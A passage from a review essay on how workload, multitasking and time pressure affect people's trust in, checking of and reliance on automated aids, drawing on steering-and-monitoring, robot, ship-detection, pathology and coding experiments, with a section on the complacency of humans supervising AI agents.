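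The fall in the equal priority group has by far the strongest support of the four results, and it comes from the experiment in which people felt the extra load. Process scores also fell when steering was hard (a Bayes factor of 22.86), with no good evidence that priorities affected them. The 2022 experiment therefore deserves more weight than the 2019 one as evidence about workload and stated trust, and its results point in the opposite direction. The researchers did not vary the stakes, so the 2022 experiment provides no evidence about their effect.

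The effect of priorities was the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They had predicted that load would lower trust among people who put the steering first, because they would have the least attention left for the gauges, and that the effect would disappear in the equal priority group. Sato lists this as the ninth hypothesis in his thesis on the same design. The 2022 paper suggests that the reversal occurred because people who concentrated on steering had no spare attention for the monitor at either level of difficulty, so harder steering could not reduce it further.

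The eye-tracking data provide little support for this explanation. People who prioritized steering looked at the gauges 10% of the time, compared with 14% in the other group. But when steering became harder, the time spent looking at the gauges fell from 13% to 11% across the whole sample, and there was slight evidence against a difference between the groups in the size of that drop. If looking at the gauges less lowers trust, performance scores should have fallen in both groups.

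The results also count against the simpler explanation that the wording of the trust scale leads people to rate the aid lower when they are doing badly themselves. Performance trust did not change in the tracking priority group, which missed its steering goal by a wide margin when the steering was hard. Trust fell in the equal priority group, even though that group came close to its goal.

### How later papers describe the 2019 result

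The threat experiment appeared online in 2019 and in print in 2020, and later papers usually cite the print date. Sato and colleagues write in the introduction to their 2022 paper that load lowered performance-based trust only when operators perceived high risk. This reverses the result, since trust fell in the group that had not received the threat and rose in the group that had. The mistake also affects their closing remarks, where they suggest that greater perceived risk might increase the load effects they had just found.

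Elsewhere, the same paper cites the experiment, together with Karpinsky's, as evidence that harder steering lowers trust in general and makes people look less at the aided task. The 2019 analysis had found substantial evidence against an overall effect of load on trust, and no clear difference in how long people looked at the gauges. A reader could therefore find the same 38 people cited as evidence for three different claims. The data resemble only the first, that load raises trust when stakes are high. The other two are that load lowers trust when stakes are high and that it lowers trust whatever the stakes.

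The 2022 paper also has an error in its own results. The researchers correctly write that performance trust was lower when the steering was hard, but they give the average as 44.18 for hard steering and 41.62 for easy. The scores of the two groups show that these figures are swapped. Someone who copied only the numbers into a review would wrongly record that trust rose when the steering was hard.

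### Does looking less lower trust?

The attention account doesn't explain why looking at the gauges less would lower an operator's rating of the monitor. She would know less about the monitor, which would make her rating less accurate but not necessarily lower. She might overlook the false alarms and think the monitor is better than it is.

One possible reason is that true warnings are easier to misread than false alarms. If the red light comes on and a participant overlooks the gauge that has strayed, she will mistake a correct warning for a false alarm. The reverse mistake is harder to make, because after a false alarm there is no faulty gauge to find. The error rates in the 2022 experiment fit this pattern. Under high load, errors after true warnings rose from 6% to 9%, while errors after false alarms stayed about the same. But with 28 true warnings in a block, a rise of three percentage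 points is less than one additional error, which hardly seems enough to lower a trust score by five points.

*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found that people with higher performance trust looked at the aided task less often. Most researchers would expect this. According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of methods, researchers usually treat frequent looking at the automation as a sign of low trust, since someone who believes in the aid has less reason to watch it.

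Both patterns may be real, because people who trust the monitor more can look at the gauges less than others do, even if a change in conditions lowers both trust and looking for everyone. Suppose one operator rates her trust in the monitor at 50 and glances at the gauges ten times a minute, while a colleague's trust is 40 and the colleague glances fifteen times. Harder steering might lower each operator's trust by five points and their glances by two a minute. The first operator would still trust the monitor more and look at the gauges less than her colleague, although trust and looking had both fallen for each of them. The meta-analysis therefore does not refute the attention account, but it removes the most obvious evidence for it.

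Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, had 75 people do the steering and monitoring tasks over three sessions, again with a warning system that was 70% reliable. Over time, performance trust rose and people looked at the gauges less and less. The researchers interpret the rise as a sign that repeated exposure helps people match their trust to what the system can do. That would be true only if people began by underrating the system. The same two trends would also fit if people watched less because they had grown too comfortable.

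How people move their eyes may matter more than how long they look at one place. Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, calculated how random people's eye movements were as they steered, monitored gauges and handled radio messages. The more random the movements, the harder it is to predict where a person will look next from where they are looking now. Eye movements became less random when the steering needed more continuous attention. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace*, reanalysed data from one of Sato's MATB experiments and found that people with more random eye movements had higher performance trust.

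Together, these two findings suggest a revised attention account. Harder steering might make an operator's gaze follow a fixed routine, and she might then miss more of the occasions when seeing the monitor at work would build her trust. This is still a guess, because the link between gaze and trust is a correlation. It is equally plausible that an operator who trusts the monitor feels free to let her eyes wander.

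Other ways of adding load do not always affect trust. Sato, Jackson and Yamani (2024), in *Number of Interrupting Events Influences Response Time in Multitasking, but not Trust*, varied how often other events interrupted people during a simulated flight. The number of interruptions affected how quickly people responded but not how much they trusted the automation. The effect of load on trust may therefore be specific to tasks that require continuous visual attention, such as steering. If so, the effect would apply more readily to a driver or a surgeon than to a dispatcher whose work arrives in separate calls.

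Researchers have begun to ask the same question about advice from AI. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how people revise their trust from one decision to the next, and reports evidence that load affects some of the ways they do this but not others. Such an effect would differ from a general rise or fall in trust. For example, a busy person might keep trusting a poor aid too much and a good one too little, because she takes in less of the evidence about how good each one is.

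### A robot that gained trust under load

The clearest evidence that load can raise stated trust comes from a different kind of task. In *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked 54 people aged 18 to 31 to build a ten-block pyramid with a robot. Each participant took turns with the robot's software to place blocks using the same robotic arm, which the participant controlled from a keyboard. Blocks in higher layers earned more money, but if the pyramid collapsed, the participant lost everything earned in that session. Before each of the robot's turns, the participant could take over the arm but would lose the reward for that block.

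Each person did three versions of the task, in random order. In the easy version, they could see the blocks directly. In the middle version, they had to work from two camera pictures on a screen. In the hard version, the researchers inverted those pictures, so what the person saw no longer matched the way the arm moved. The inversion made the task harder only for the person, and the robot placed its blocks about as well in all three versions.

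People reported a higher workload in the hard version than in the easy one (p = 0.041). They also reported more trust in the robot (p = 0.0494) on a five-item questionnaire, with questions such as how far they could count on it. Trust also rose more from its level before the task after the hard version than after the easy one (p = 0.026). The middle version did not differ significantly from either of the others. People also gave the robot more after the hard version than after the easy one in a dictator game, in which one player decides how much to give another. Economists usually treat this game as a measure of generosity, so it is weaker evidence about trust than the questionnaire.

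The first p-value for trust is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and making several comparisons between versions made it more likely that one would fall below the threshold by chance. However, the results after the hard version agree with each other. Taken at face value, they contradict what happened when steering got harder in the MATB.

An explanation from Guo and colleagues would account for the difference. In the hard version, people needed about seven times as long as the robot to place a block, and often came close to the time limit. The robot had not improved, but it looked better beside a struggling partner. Harder steering in the MATB allows no such comparison, because the monitor does not steer, so operators cannot see it succeed at the task they are failing. The extra load also takes their eyes off the gauges, whereas people in the pyramid task had good reason to watch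 every block the robot placed, since one bad placement could cost them all their earnings.

The pyramids may also have stood up better in the hard version. In one analysis, Guo and colleagues counted 45 successful sessions in the easy version, 50 in the middle one and 51 in the hard one, out of 54 each. That implies nine collapses in the easy version and three in the hard one. Earnings were also higher in the hard version (p = 0.039). Participants who had just seen the pyramid stay up and collected their money may have thought well of the robot for that reason alone, although the researchers found no significant link between individuals' earnings and changes in their trust.

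Workload may raise trust only when people have something to lose, which would be a narrower version of the original claim. Everyone in this experiment had money at stake, and the threatened group in the 2019 experiment also had something to lose. In both cases, harder work went with higher trust. In Karpinsky's study, where researchers announced no penalty, harder steering lowered trust. But Guo and colleagues did not vary the stakes, and their task differs from the MATB in so many other ways that we cannot tell from the comparison whether the money was responsible. They could test this by repeating the experiment with a fixed payment. If trust still rose when the pictures were inverted, the stakes would not be needed to explain the rise.

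In the same experiment, the hard version of the task imposed the most workload and produced the highest average trust in the robot. Within that version, however, the people whose workload had risen most gained the least trust. Each additional point of workload went with a trust gain about 0.7 points smaller. The direction of the relationship between workload and trust therefore depends on whether one compares levels of task difficulty or operators' own workload ratings within the hard version.

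## Complacency when several tasks compete for attention

Harder work can draw an operator's attention away from the task the aid is there to help with, whatever its effect on her opinion of the aid. In two of the three steering experiments, people looked at the gauges less when the target drifted faster. Looking less does no harm while the aid is right, so researchers who study complacency want to know what happens when it is wrong.

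### Complacency and automation bias

Suppose a technician at a waterworks is responsible for forty pumps. An aid reports faults, and he can open any pump's pressure reading himself. The aid misses a fault about once a week, and an unnoticed fault can burn out a pump within an hour. If he opens the readings only once a shift, he is complacent, because he checks the aid less than its error rate warrants. He is just as complacent in a week when the aid catches every fault, since complacency depends on how much he checks.

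Automation bias is an error an operator makes because the aid has replaced his own search. If the aid wrongly reports a fault in pump 12, he may shut down a healthy pump without checking its reading. If the aid stays silent while pump 30 overheats, he may not notice. Both errors can happen only when the aid is wrong, and complacency makes both more likely.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) associate automation bias with incorrect advice and complacency with missing advice. They studied the first failure after people had repeatedly seen an aid work correctly, when a habit of not checking is most likely to cause harm.

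An operator can be complacent without trusting the aid. Like the network analyst with two hundred alerts an hour, the technician may distrust it and still have no time to check. Complacency is also narrower than inattention. A tired technician overlooks faults everywhere, whereas a complacent one neglects mainly the pumps that the aid covers. An experimenter can tell the two apart by leaving a few pumps without an aid.

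Checking the readings only occasionally can look exactly like complacency, even when it is sensible. If the aid missed one fault in ten years, one check per shift might be more than enough.

### The 1993 experiment

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems. The routine detected only some of the malfunctions, so people had to catch the rest.

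The routine's detection rate stayed constant, either low or high, for some participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. After about twenty minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the alternating one. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and equally well whether or not the routine's reliability changed.

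People missed the most failures when they had other work to do and the routine's reliability never changed. The single-task result shows that the failures were easy enough to see. The extra tasks alone don't explain the misses, because both groups had the same steering and fuel to manage, yet the group whose routine alternated in reliability caught far more failures.

The constant condition included a routine that performed poorly throughout, so a steady record, even a poor one, may be enough for complacency. This is surprising, since someone whose aid has failed repeatedly for twenty minutes has good reason to monitor it.

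Sato and colleagues' threat experiment could not have produced this effect because its monitor never missed a fault. An operator who ignored the gauges until the light came on would still have caught every fault. The Army aviators' automation might have produced the effect, but their trials lasted only about five minutes each, and the effect took about twenty minutes to appear in the 1993 experiment.

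Parasuraman and colleagues measured how many failures people detected, not how often they checked for them. The two can differ because someone can look straight at a gauge while thinking about fuel and fail to take in what it shows. The experiment also compared only a single task with several at once, so it does not show whether complacency keeps growing as the work gets harder.

### How competing tasks reduce checking

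In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias. Earlier writers had usually treated the two separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey proposed one model to explain both. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention.

In the 1993 task, steering probably drew attention away from monitoring because it needed constant correction and an operator who neglected it saw the result at once. The monitored systems would usually have looked the same whether she watched them or not, because the automated routine handled many of the faults. Each check would have slightly reduced her steering accuracy and usually told her nothing new, so after enough uneventful checks she probably began to leave more time between them.

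The longer an operator goes between glances at a gauge, the more failures she misses. Suppose the gauge shows a fault for ten seconds before it returns to normal. If she glances at it every ten seconds, she will see every fault. If she glances every twenty seconds, she will see about half, and every forty seconds, about a quarter. Unless someone tells her about the ones she missed, she will believe the routine is doing better than it is and will have no reason to look more often.

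An alternating routine interrupts this process. Every ten minutes it enters a period of frequent failures, when even an occasional check is likely to reveal one, and the operator learns that checking is worthwhile.

This can happen even if she does not trust the routine very much, as long as she feels that the steering needs her attention more. This explanation differs from the common idea that people stop checking because they have come to trust the machine, although such trust would make the problem worse.

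It also differs from Yamani's group's explanation of its own results, which is that people who look less come to trust the aid less. Both explanations could be right if the effect of looking less depends on the kind of error the aid makes. An operator who looks away doesn't see the faults an aid misses, so her opinion of it may improve. But if the aid's errors are false alarms, the red light draws her attention to every one, however little she looks otherwise. Karpinsky and colleagues found that the kind of error made no difference to trust, which counts against this idea, but a direct test would combine each kind of error with easy and hard steering.

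### Does load make people use an aid more?

Other researchers have measured how much people use an aid when they are busy. McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2011), in *Understanding the Effect of Workload on Automation Use for Younger and Older Adults*, were interested in ordinary users of different ages, because automation is spreading into transport and the home. Daly (2002), in *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, was interested in military commanders whose information systems an enemy might have tampered with.

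For his master's thesis, Daly ran an experiment in a simulated command centre, manipulating participants' trust in the automation and their task load. People who trusted the automation more also used it more, as earlier studies had found, but high task load appeared to weaken that link.

A weaker link between trust and use could have two opposite causes. Suppose that at a relaxed pace, a controller who trusts the system uses it for eight decisions out of ten, and one who distrusts it uses it for three. If the pace doubles and the distrustful controller starts using it for seven, trust no longer makes much difference because both rely on the system heavily. But trust would matter just as little if the distrustful controller stayed at three and the trusting one dropped to four, perhaps because he no longer had time to set the system up. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing the average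 level of use, which rises in the first and falls in the second.

In 2004, Biros, Daly and Gunsch published an article on task load, trust and the detection of deception. Later researchers cite it for the finding that people relied more on automation when their workload was higher, which fits the case in which the distrustful controller gives in and relies on the aid. Daly's thesis probably describes the same experiment, since Biros chaired the committee that examined it and Gunsch was a member, so the thesis and the article should count as one piece of evidence.

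Daly also describes a 1996 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick on automated aids and unreliable information. People used the automation more as the information took more work to verify, regardless of how reliable it was. Here the load came from the checking itself. A commander might make one phone call to confirm a report, but accept what the screen shows if confirming it would take six.

These findings suggest that workload can raise reliance among people who report low trust. The Army aviators also accepted more prompts when they reported higher workload, but this is weaker evidence. If workload does have this effect, a trust questionnaire would be least useful for predicting how much the busiest people rely on the aid.

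### Finding the hostile ship

Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, measured more directly how often people follow an aid when it is wrong. They analysed data from 126 people recruited online and not selected for naval experience. Each participant steered a ship on a screen with six others. Five moved independently of the participant's ship, while the sixth either hunted it by closing in or shadowed it by copying its movements. The participant had to identify the hostile ship and decide whether it was hunting or shadowing.

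People could find out only by moving and watching which ships reacted. Every ship departed from its plan on about a quarter of its moves, so a single reaction was weak evidence and people had to remember several moves at once. They could make between 5 and 35 moves before answering. A random guess had a one in twelve chance of being right, and unaided people in earlier experiments were right about half the time.

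From the sixth move, an aid turned the most suspicious ship yellow. It counted how often each ship had moved as a hunter or a shadower would, and updated its choice after every move. Participants did eight trials without the aid, sixteen with it, then two more without. Half the participants also saw a short explanation beneath the display, with the number of recent moves that fitted the suspected behaviour.

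With the aid, participants were right 75% of the time. The aid itself picked the right ship in 87% of trials. People agreed with it in 87% of trials overall and in 71% of the trials in which it was wrong. From these figures one can estimate what happened in a typical hundred aided trials:

| | Person followed the aid | Person rejected the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid was right (87 trials) | about 78 | about 9 |
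| Aid was wrong (13 trials) | about 9 | about 4 |

Patton and colleagues correctly conclude that participants were not simply obeying the aid, since they would then have agreed with it every time. But when the aid was wrong, participants still followed it in about seven cases out of ten. Some of those cases may not have been automation bias. The aid and the participant relied on the same ship movements, so a patrolling ship that happened to keep pace with the participant could have led both to the same wrong answer. To find out how much the yellow highlight contributed, researchers would have to show the same movements to people without an aid and count how many chose the same wrong ship.

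People made about 16 moves per trial with the aid and 20 without it, which is a better indication that the aid replaced their own search. Stopping early also made it less useful, because the aid became more accurate as it gathered evidence. In simulations, its accuracy levelled off at 94% after about 24 moves.

When the researchers took the aid away for the last two trials, people were right less often than at the start, despite the practice in between. They now made about 17 moves before answering, so they seem to have kept the shorter search they had adopted with the aid. Participants who made more moves tended to be more accurate. Patton and colleagues attribute the decline to the demands of the task, which they say left people no spare capacity to learn from the aid. Both explanations may be right, and two trials per person are too few to choose between them.

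Explanations raised people's stated trust in the aid, but did not lead them to follow it much more often or help them see when it was wrong. People who saw explanations rated their trust at 5.49 out of 7, compared with 5.03 for those who did not, a significant difference. Those who saw explanations followed the aid in 88% of trials, and the others in 86%. When the aid was wrong, the two groups followed it in 74% and 68% of trials, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance.

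The experiment does not show how workload affects any of this, because Patton and colleagues gave everyone the same demanding task. Without an easier version for comparison, the average rating of 5.26 is little evidence of the effect of difficulty. Patton and colleagues had expected trust to be high because the task was demanding, and cited Sato and colleagues' threat experiment as evidence that trust increases with task difficulty, but that experiment found no general increase.

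### How much checking is enough?

Judged by their scores, participants in the ship task relied on the aid too little, even though they followed its wrong advice 71% of the time. They would have scored higher by following every recommendation. They rejected about 13 in every hundred, and about nine of those were right. Rejecting the four wrong ones helped only if they then picked the right ship, so overruling the aid lost them at least five correct identifications per hundred trials.

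Critics of the idea of complacency argue that every check takes time from something else, and that most checks of a good aid find nothing. An operator who rarely checks may have judged correctly that her attention is more useful elsewhere, and she will occasionally miss a failure even if her policy is the best available. After an accident, investigators see the one skipped check that she needed, but not the hundreds she skipped without harm or the other problems she dealt with in the time she saved.

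The objection means that a missed failure cannot prove complacency, but the concept is still meaningful. Anyone who calls an operator complacent needs a standard for how much checking would have been enough. That depends on how often the aid is wrong, how much harm an undetected error would do, how likely a check is to reveal it, and what the operator has to neglect to check. The risk of a burnt-out pump may justify the waterworks technician looking at the readings every half hour, but it might not if they took twenty minutes to load.

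The 1993 experiment partly provides a standard, because people with the alternating routine show what busy operators could achieve. But their better detection may have come with worse steering or fuel management. If so, people with the constant routine might have made a reasonable trade-off, and judging which group did better overall would require deciding how much each task mattered. The argument that participants were complacent is stronger for those whose routine was constantly poor. An aid that often fails needs frequent checks, and it is hard to see why it should need fewer than one that fails often only half the time.

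An operator can check too little and overrule too much at the same time. In the ship task, participants would have gained from following the aid more, but they might have gained even more from making a few extra moves before answering, which would have improved both the aid's evidence and their own.

### People who supervise AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a multi-step task by itself. A person who supervises several agents may have to read their findings, approve their actions or catch their mistakes, often while doing other work. The research on complacency seems directly relevant, but most of it predates such systems.

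Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, apply it to a fire control technician on a submarine. The technician operates the combat control system, tracks other vessels and helps plan the use of weapons. In the arrangement they describe, he also monitors the security of a network of nearly a thousand devices. AI software investigates anything unusual and produces a reasoning trace, a step-by-step justification of its verdict, for him to review, but the traces arrive faster than anyone could read them.

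Designers usually decide which cases need human review based on a case's risk or the AI's confidence. Conklin and colleagues argue that this assumes the reviewer is always equally able to review. For a sailor reviewing cases on a submarine, they propose estimating workload from data the submarine already records, such as its depth and the number of vessels nearby, and adjusting how much material reaches the sailor. They acknowledge that if the system handles more cases by itself, the sailor may learn to approve the rest without thinking. They would therefore record every case for later audit and require the sailor to review a sample at intervals.

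The paper reports no experiment and presents as a hypothesis its central claim that data about the surroundings can predict when human review gets worse. For the link between load and complacency, it relies on Parasuraman and Manzey's review. Its estimate also measures task load, although the paper calls it cognitive load. Task load can rise without people feeling much busier, as in the threat experiment, so a count of nearby vessels may be a poor guide to how much attention an experienced sailor has left.

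The workplace figures cited on alert volume mostly concern alert fatigue, in which analysts learn to ignore the kinds of alert that are usually false. According to a 2023 report by the security company Vectra AI, a security team receives an average of 4,484 alerts a day (about three a minute), cannot deal with 67% of them and finds that 83% are false. Both alert fatigue and complacency can leave a real intrusion unexamined, but their causes are nearly opposite. A fatigued analyst disbelieves the aid's warnings, while a complacent one accepts its verdicts or takes the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong. A system with fewer false alarms should reduce alert fatigue, but it could also give people less reason to check.

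A little direct evidence on how security analysts work with AI comes from a study by Singh and colleagues (2025), cited by Conklin and colleagues. It followed analysts in a working security centre who used large language models, which generate text. The analysts used the models mainly to make sense of events and gather context, and seldom to reach a final verdict. This is some reason to doubt that busy professionals will simply approve whatever an AI recommends, although these analysts chose when to consult a model, unlike a sailor whose display fills up by itself.

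Anyone who applies the 1993 result to AI agents has to assume that several differences do not matter:

- The competing tasks in 1993 were manual. Someone whose whole job is to supervise six agents has no steering to do, and it is uncertain whether six automated tasks compete with one another in the same way.
- A participant in 1993 could check the automatic routine by looking at the display. To check an agent, a supervisor may have to read a long trace, and the trace may not reflect how the AI really reached its answer.
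- Complacency appeared when reliability was constant. An agent may be excellent at one kind of task and poor at the next, which should keep its supervisor alert if she notices the failures. If she does not notice them, the agent will seem constant to her.

The last two differences suggest that the problem could be worse with agents than with gauges, but the 1993 experiment cannot confirm this inference.

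Developers of agents can easily count how often users approve an agent's requests, but a high approval rate would not show that users are complacent. If 95% of requests are harmless, a user who approves 95% of all requests may have read each one carefully or may have approved nearly all of them without reading. In the ship experiment, people accepted most of the aid's mistakes, even though they agreed with it in 87% of trials and it was right in 87% of trials, which looks like perfect calibration. The problem was visible only when the trials in which the aid was wrong were examined separately. To detect complacency among users of agents, developers would likewise need to measure the share of bad requests that users refuse.

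Some supervisors will also have more requests than they can read. Suppose six agents each ask for approval every five minutes, and each request takes a minute to read properly. They generate 72 minutes of reading per hour. Even a supervisor who does nothing else must leave at least one request in six unread or skim some of them, and she will have to skip or skim more if she has other work. She checks less than the agents' errors warrant, but more diligence would not solve this because she does not have enough time to read every request properly. Her employer would have to give her fewer agents or decide which requests can go ahead without her approval.

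## Time pressure and task difficulty

Time pressure often comes with multitasking, but either can occur alone. A supervisor with 72 minutes of reading to do every hour is short of time even if reading is her only task. A decision can also be difficult without any hurry or distraction.

Suppose a border officer compares travellers' faces with their passport photos, and software gives a verdict on each match. Usually she has ten seconds for each traveller, the photos are recent and she has nothing else to do. If two flights land at once and she has only four seconds for each traveller, she can still recognise a mismatch but has less time to look for it. If she has the usual ten seconds but the photos are ten years old, she may study both faces the whole time and still be unsure. If the photos are recent and the pace is normal but she also has to answer a radio, she spends part of each ten seconds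 on the radio.

A deadline gives the officer less time to check the software, a hard task makes her own judgment less accurate, and a second task divides her attention. Any of these could make her rely on the software, but they call for different remedies. More time would help little with the old photos, because she could check them and still be unsure whether the software is wrong. A hurried officer also makes more mistakes, and every radio call takes time, so an experiment that changes one pressure may partly change another.

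### Pathologists against the clock

Before a laboratory tests a tumour's DNA, a pathologist has to judge whether the tissue sample contains enough tumour cells. Pathologists usually estimate the percentage of tumour cells by eye because counting them takes too long. If they overestimate it, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work in pathology to make such estimates for 20 images. All but three were pathologists, and just over half had more than fifteen years' experience. They first judged the images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an estimate from an AI system. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system that the researchers had trained. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made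 substantial errors on the rest.

| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases (percentage points) | 19.42 | 27.79 |

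The reliance score is a variant of weight of advice bounded between 0 and 1. It rose significantly, from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017).

The researchers counted a judgement as overturned if it crossed a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one common DNA test requires. The expert had to have been on the correct side of 25% when working alone, while the AI and the expert's second estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of the 560 aided judgements, or about 7%, and no more often under time pressure. The share must have been higher among cases in which the expert had been right and the AI was wrong, because the 560 judgements include those in which the AI was right.

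Correct advice fixed a wrong judgement in only 29 cases. At the 25% threshold, the AI's advice therefore did slightly more harm than good, although it brought the average estimate closer to the truth.

Rosbach and colleagues found larger errors in the overturned cases under time pressure and concluded that it made automation bias more severe. The evidence is weak because each condition had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a gap this large would arise by chance nearly one time in five.

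The aided round always came second, so some of the improvement with AI may be due to practice or to having seen the images before. The order cannot explain why reliance was higher under the time limit, because both conditions were measured in the second round. But the two-week gap can, because people who judge the same slide twice give somewhat different figures, and the reliance score counts any change as movement towards the AI. If an expert first says 30%, the AI gives 50% and she then says 20%, she has moved away from the advice, but her score is still 10 / (10 + 30), or 0.25. Hurried estimates are probably less consistent, which would raise the score even if nobody gave the AI's advice more weight.

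A second analysis took the direction of change into account by estimating how strongly the AI and the expert's own earlier estimate each influenced the final estimate. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the time limit and 0.48 with it, while the earlier estimate's weight was 0.57 without the limit and 0.50 with it. This supports the conclusion that reliance on the AI rose, but the analysis has a related weakness. Participants seem to have judged the same images under the time limit in both rounds, and a rushed first estimate is a poorer record of what an expert believes. The analysis would then attribute some of the influence of the expert's own judgement to the AI. A group that did both rounds without AI would have shown how much people's estimates change anyway.

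### Conflicting results on deadlines

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) found a clearer effect in a simulated drone task, in which people searched for targets with an automated aid. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable and hurt their performance when it was not. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) describes a related experiment by Rice and Keller, in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Hurried people followed the aid and did as well as it did or better. A deadline can therefore help by leaving people no time to overrule good advice, the mistake that lost participants points in the hostile ship task.

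In a luggage-screening study, *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image. Some worked alone, while others had an aid of high or low reliability. When the advice came before people inspected the image, the shorter time reduced performance about equally with and without the aid. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter time reduced performance only for people working alone. Time pressure never improved overall performance, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

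Later papers date this work to 2022, when it appeared in print, and Rosbach and colleagues cite it as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short. In their summary, Rieger and Manzey report only on performance, which can fall under time pressure even if reliance stays the same, because people's own inspection gets worse. The conflict with the drone experiments is therefore smaller than it appears. Some conflict remains, because hurried screeners' results should have moved closer to those of the highly reliable aid if they had followed it much more often, and their results did not.

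Differences between the experiments might explain this. The 2013 follow-up found that time pressure helped mainly when targets were hard to find, so the luggage images may have been too easy for the effect to appear. The luggage screeners also each worked at both speeds, whereas the drone experiments seem to have compared separate groups. An experiment with logic puzzles suggests that this difference in design could matter a great deal.

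In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose medicines for sick aliens by applying rules to each alien's symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers applied time pressure with an on-screen clock that allowed a "recommended" 60 seconds for each alien and turned red when the time ran out. Nothing else happened if people took longer.

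In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clock. Those who saw the AI's recommendation at the outset followed 51% of its inferior or wrong recommendations without the clock and 56% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). But people kept working fast after the clock disappeared, so the blocks without it were no longer a fair comparison. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore assigned each of 316 people to a single condition for twenty minutes. In each pair of figures below, the first is for people without the clock and the second is for people with it.

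| When people saw the AI's recommendation | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy score (0 to 1) | Inferior or wrong recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 86, 44 | 0.66, 0.51 | – |
| Before answering | 76, 41 | 0.77, 0.74 | 41%, 59% |
| After giving a first answer | 79, 55 | 0.79, 0.76 | 36%, 44% |

When the recommendation came first, time pressure made people follow significantly more bad advice (p = 0.008). Swaroop and colleagues call this over-reliance, but the trade-off seems worthwhile, since people nearly halved their time and lost only 0.03 in accuracy, while those without AI lost 0.15. Counting only the bad advice people follow leaves out the time and effort they save by accepting good advice.

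If people keep their hurried habits after a deadline is removed, studies that test the same people with and without one will tend to underestimate the deadline's effect. This applies to the luggage screeners and, to a lesser extent, to the pathologists.

The effect of time pressure may also depend on when it occurs. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Less time for the first answer had no consistent effect on reliance, but less time to revise it usually lowered reliance. People under a deadline may give whichever answer is quickest, either by accepting advice that is already on the screen or by keeping an answer they have already given. This would explain most of these results, though not the luggage experiment in which the advice came first.

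Time pressure can also reduce checking without changing how often people accept advice. In a later luggage study, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) measured how much of each image people uncovered as they searched. People under time pressure uncovered less of the images that contained no target. They were also more likely to miss dangerous items, even with an aid. People without an aid would presumably cut their search short too, so haste alone may be responsible.

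### Longer tasks

In most of these experiments, people make each decision in seconds and get one piece of advice for it. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2009) describes a simulated missile-planning task in which people could choose when to ask for automated help in matching missiles to missions. They asked for help more often when the timing requirements changed late in the mission, but did not significantly change how they solved the problem.

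Software developers can ask an AI to write an entire program or only to explain an error message. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, recorded 40 experienced freelancers as they built web applications with AI tools of their choice. Half had one hour and half had four. A language model divided each recording into steps and estimated how many steps an average person would have needed without AI. The offloading score is the fraction of those steps that the AI saved. If a developer took 150 steps and an average person would have needed 250 without AI, the score is (250 − 150) / 250, or 0.4.

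The average score was 0.451 with one hour and 0.308 with four (p = 0.018). Developers with one hour reused the AI's output directly in 25.6% of their interactions, compared with 11.9% for the others, and rejected it less often.

This is weaker support than it seems, because Padmakumar and colleagues ran the comparison to validate their score. They assumed, partly based on the experiments by Rice and by Swaroop, that time pressure raises reliance, and took the higher score under the one-hour limit as a sign that the score works. The result therefore can't also be independent evidence for that assumption. Their other measures did not differ significantly, although the share of code that came from the AI was higher under the one-hour limit (15.2% versus 5.2%, p = 0.072). Average workload ratings were almost identical, at 3.63 and 3.56. Developers with a quarter of the time apparently did not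 feel much busier, perhaps because they gave more of the work to the AI.

### Difficult decisions

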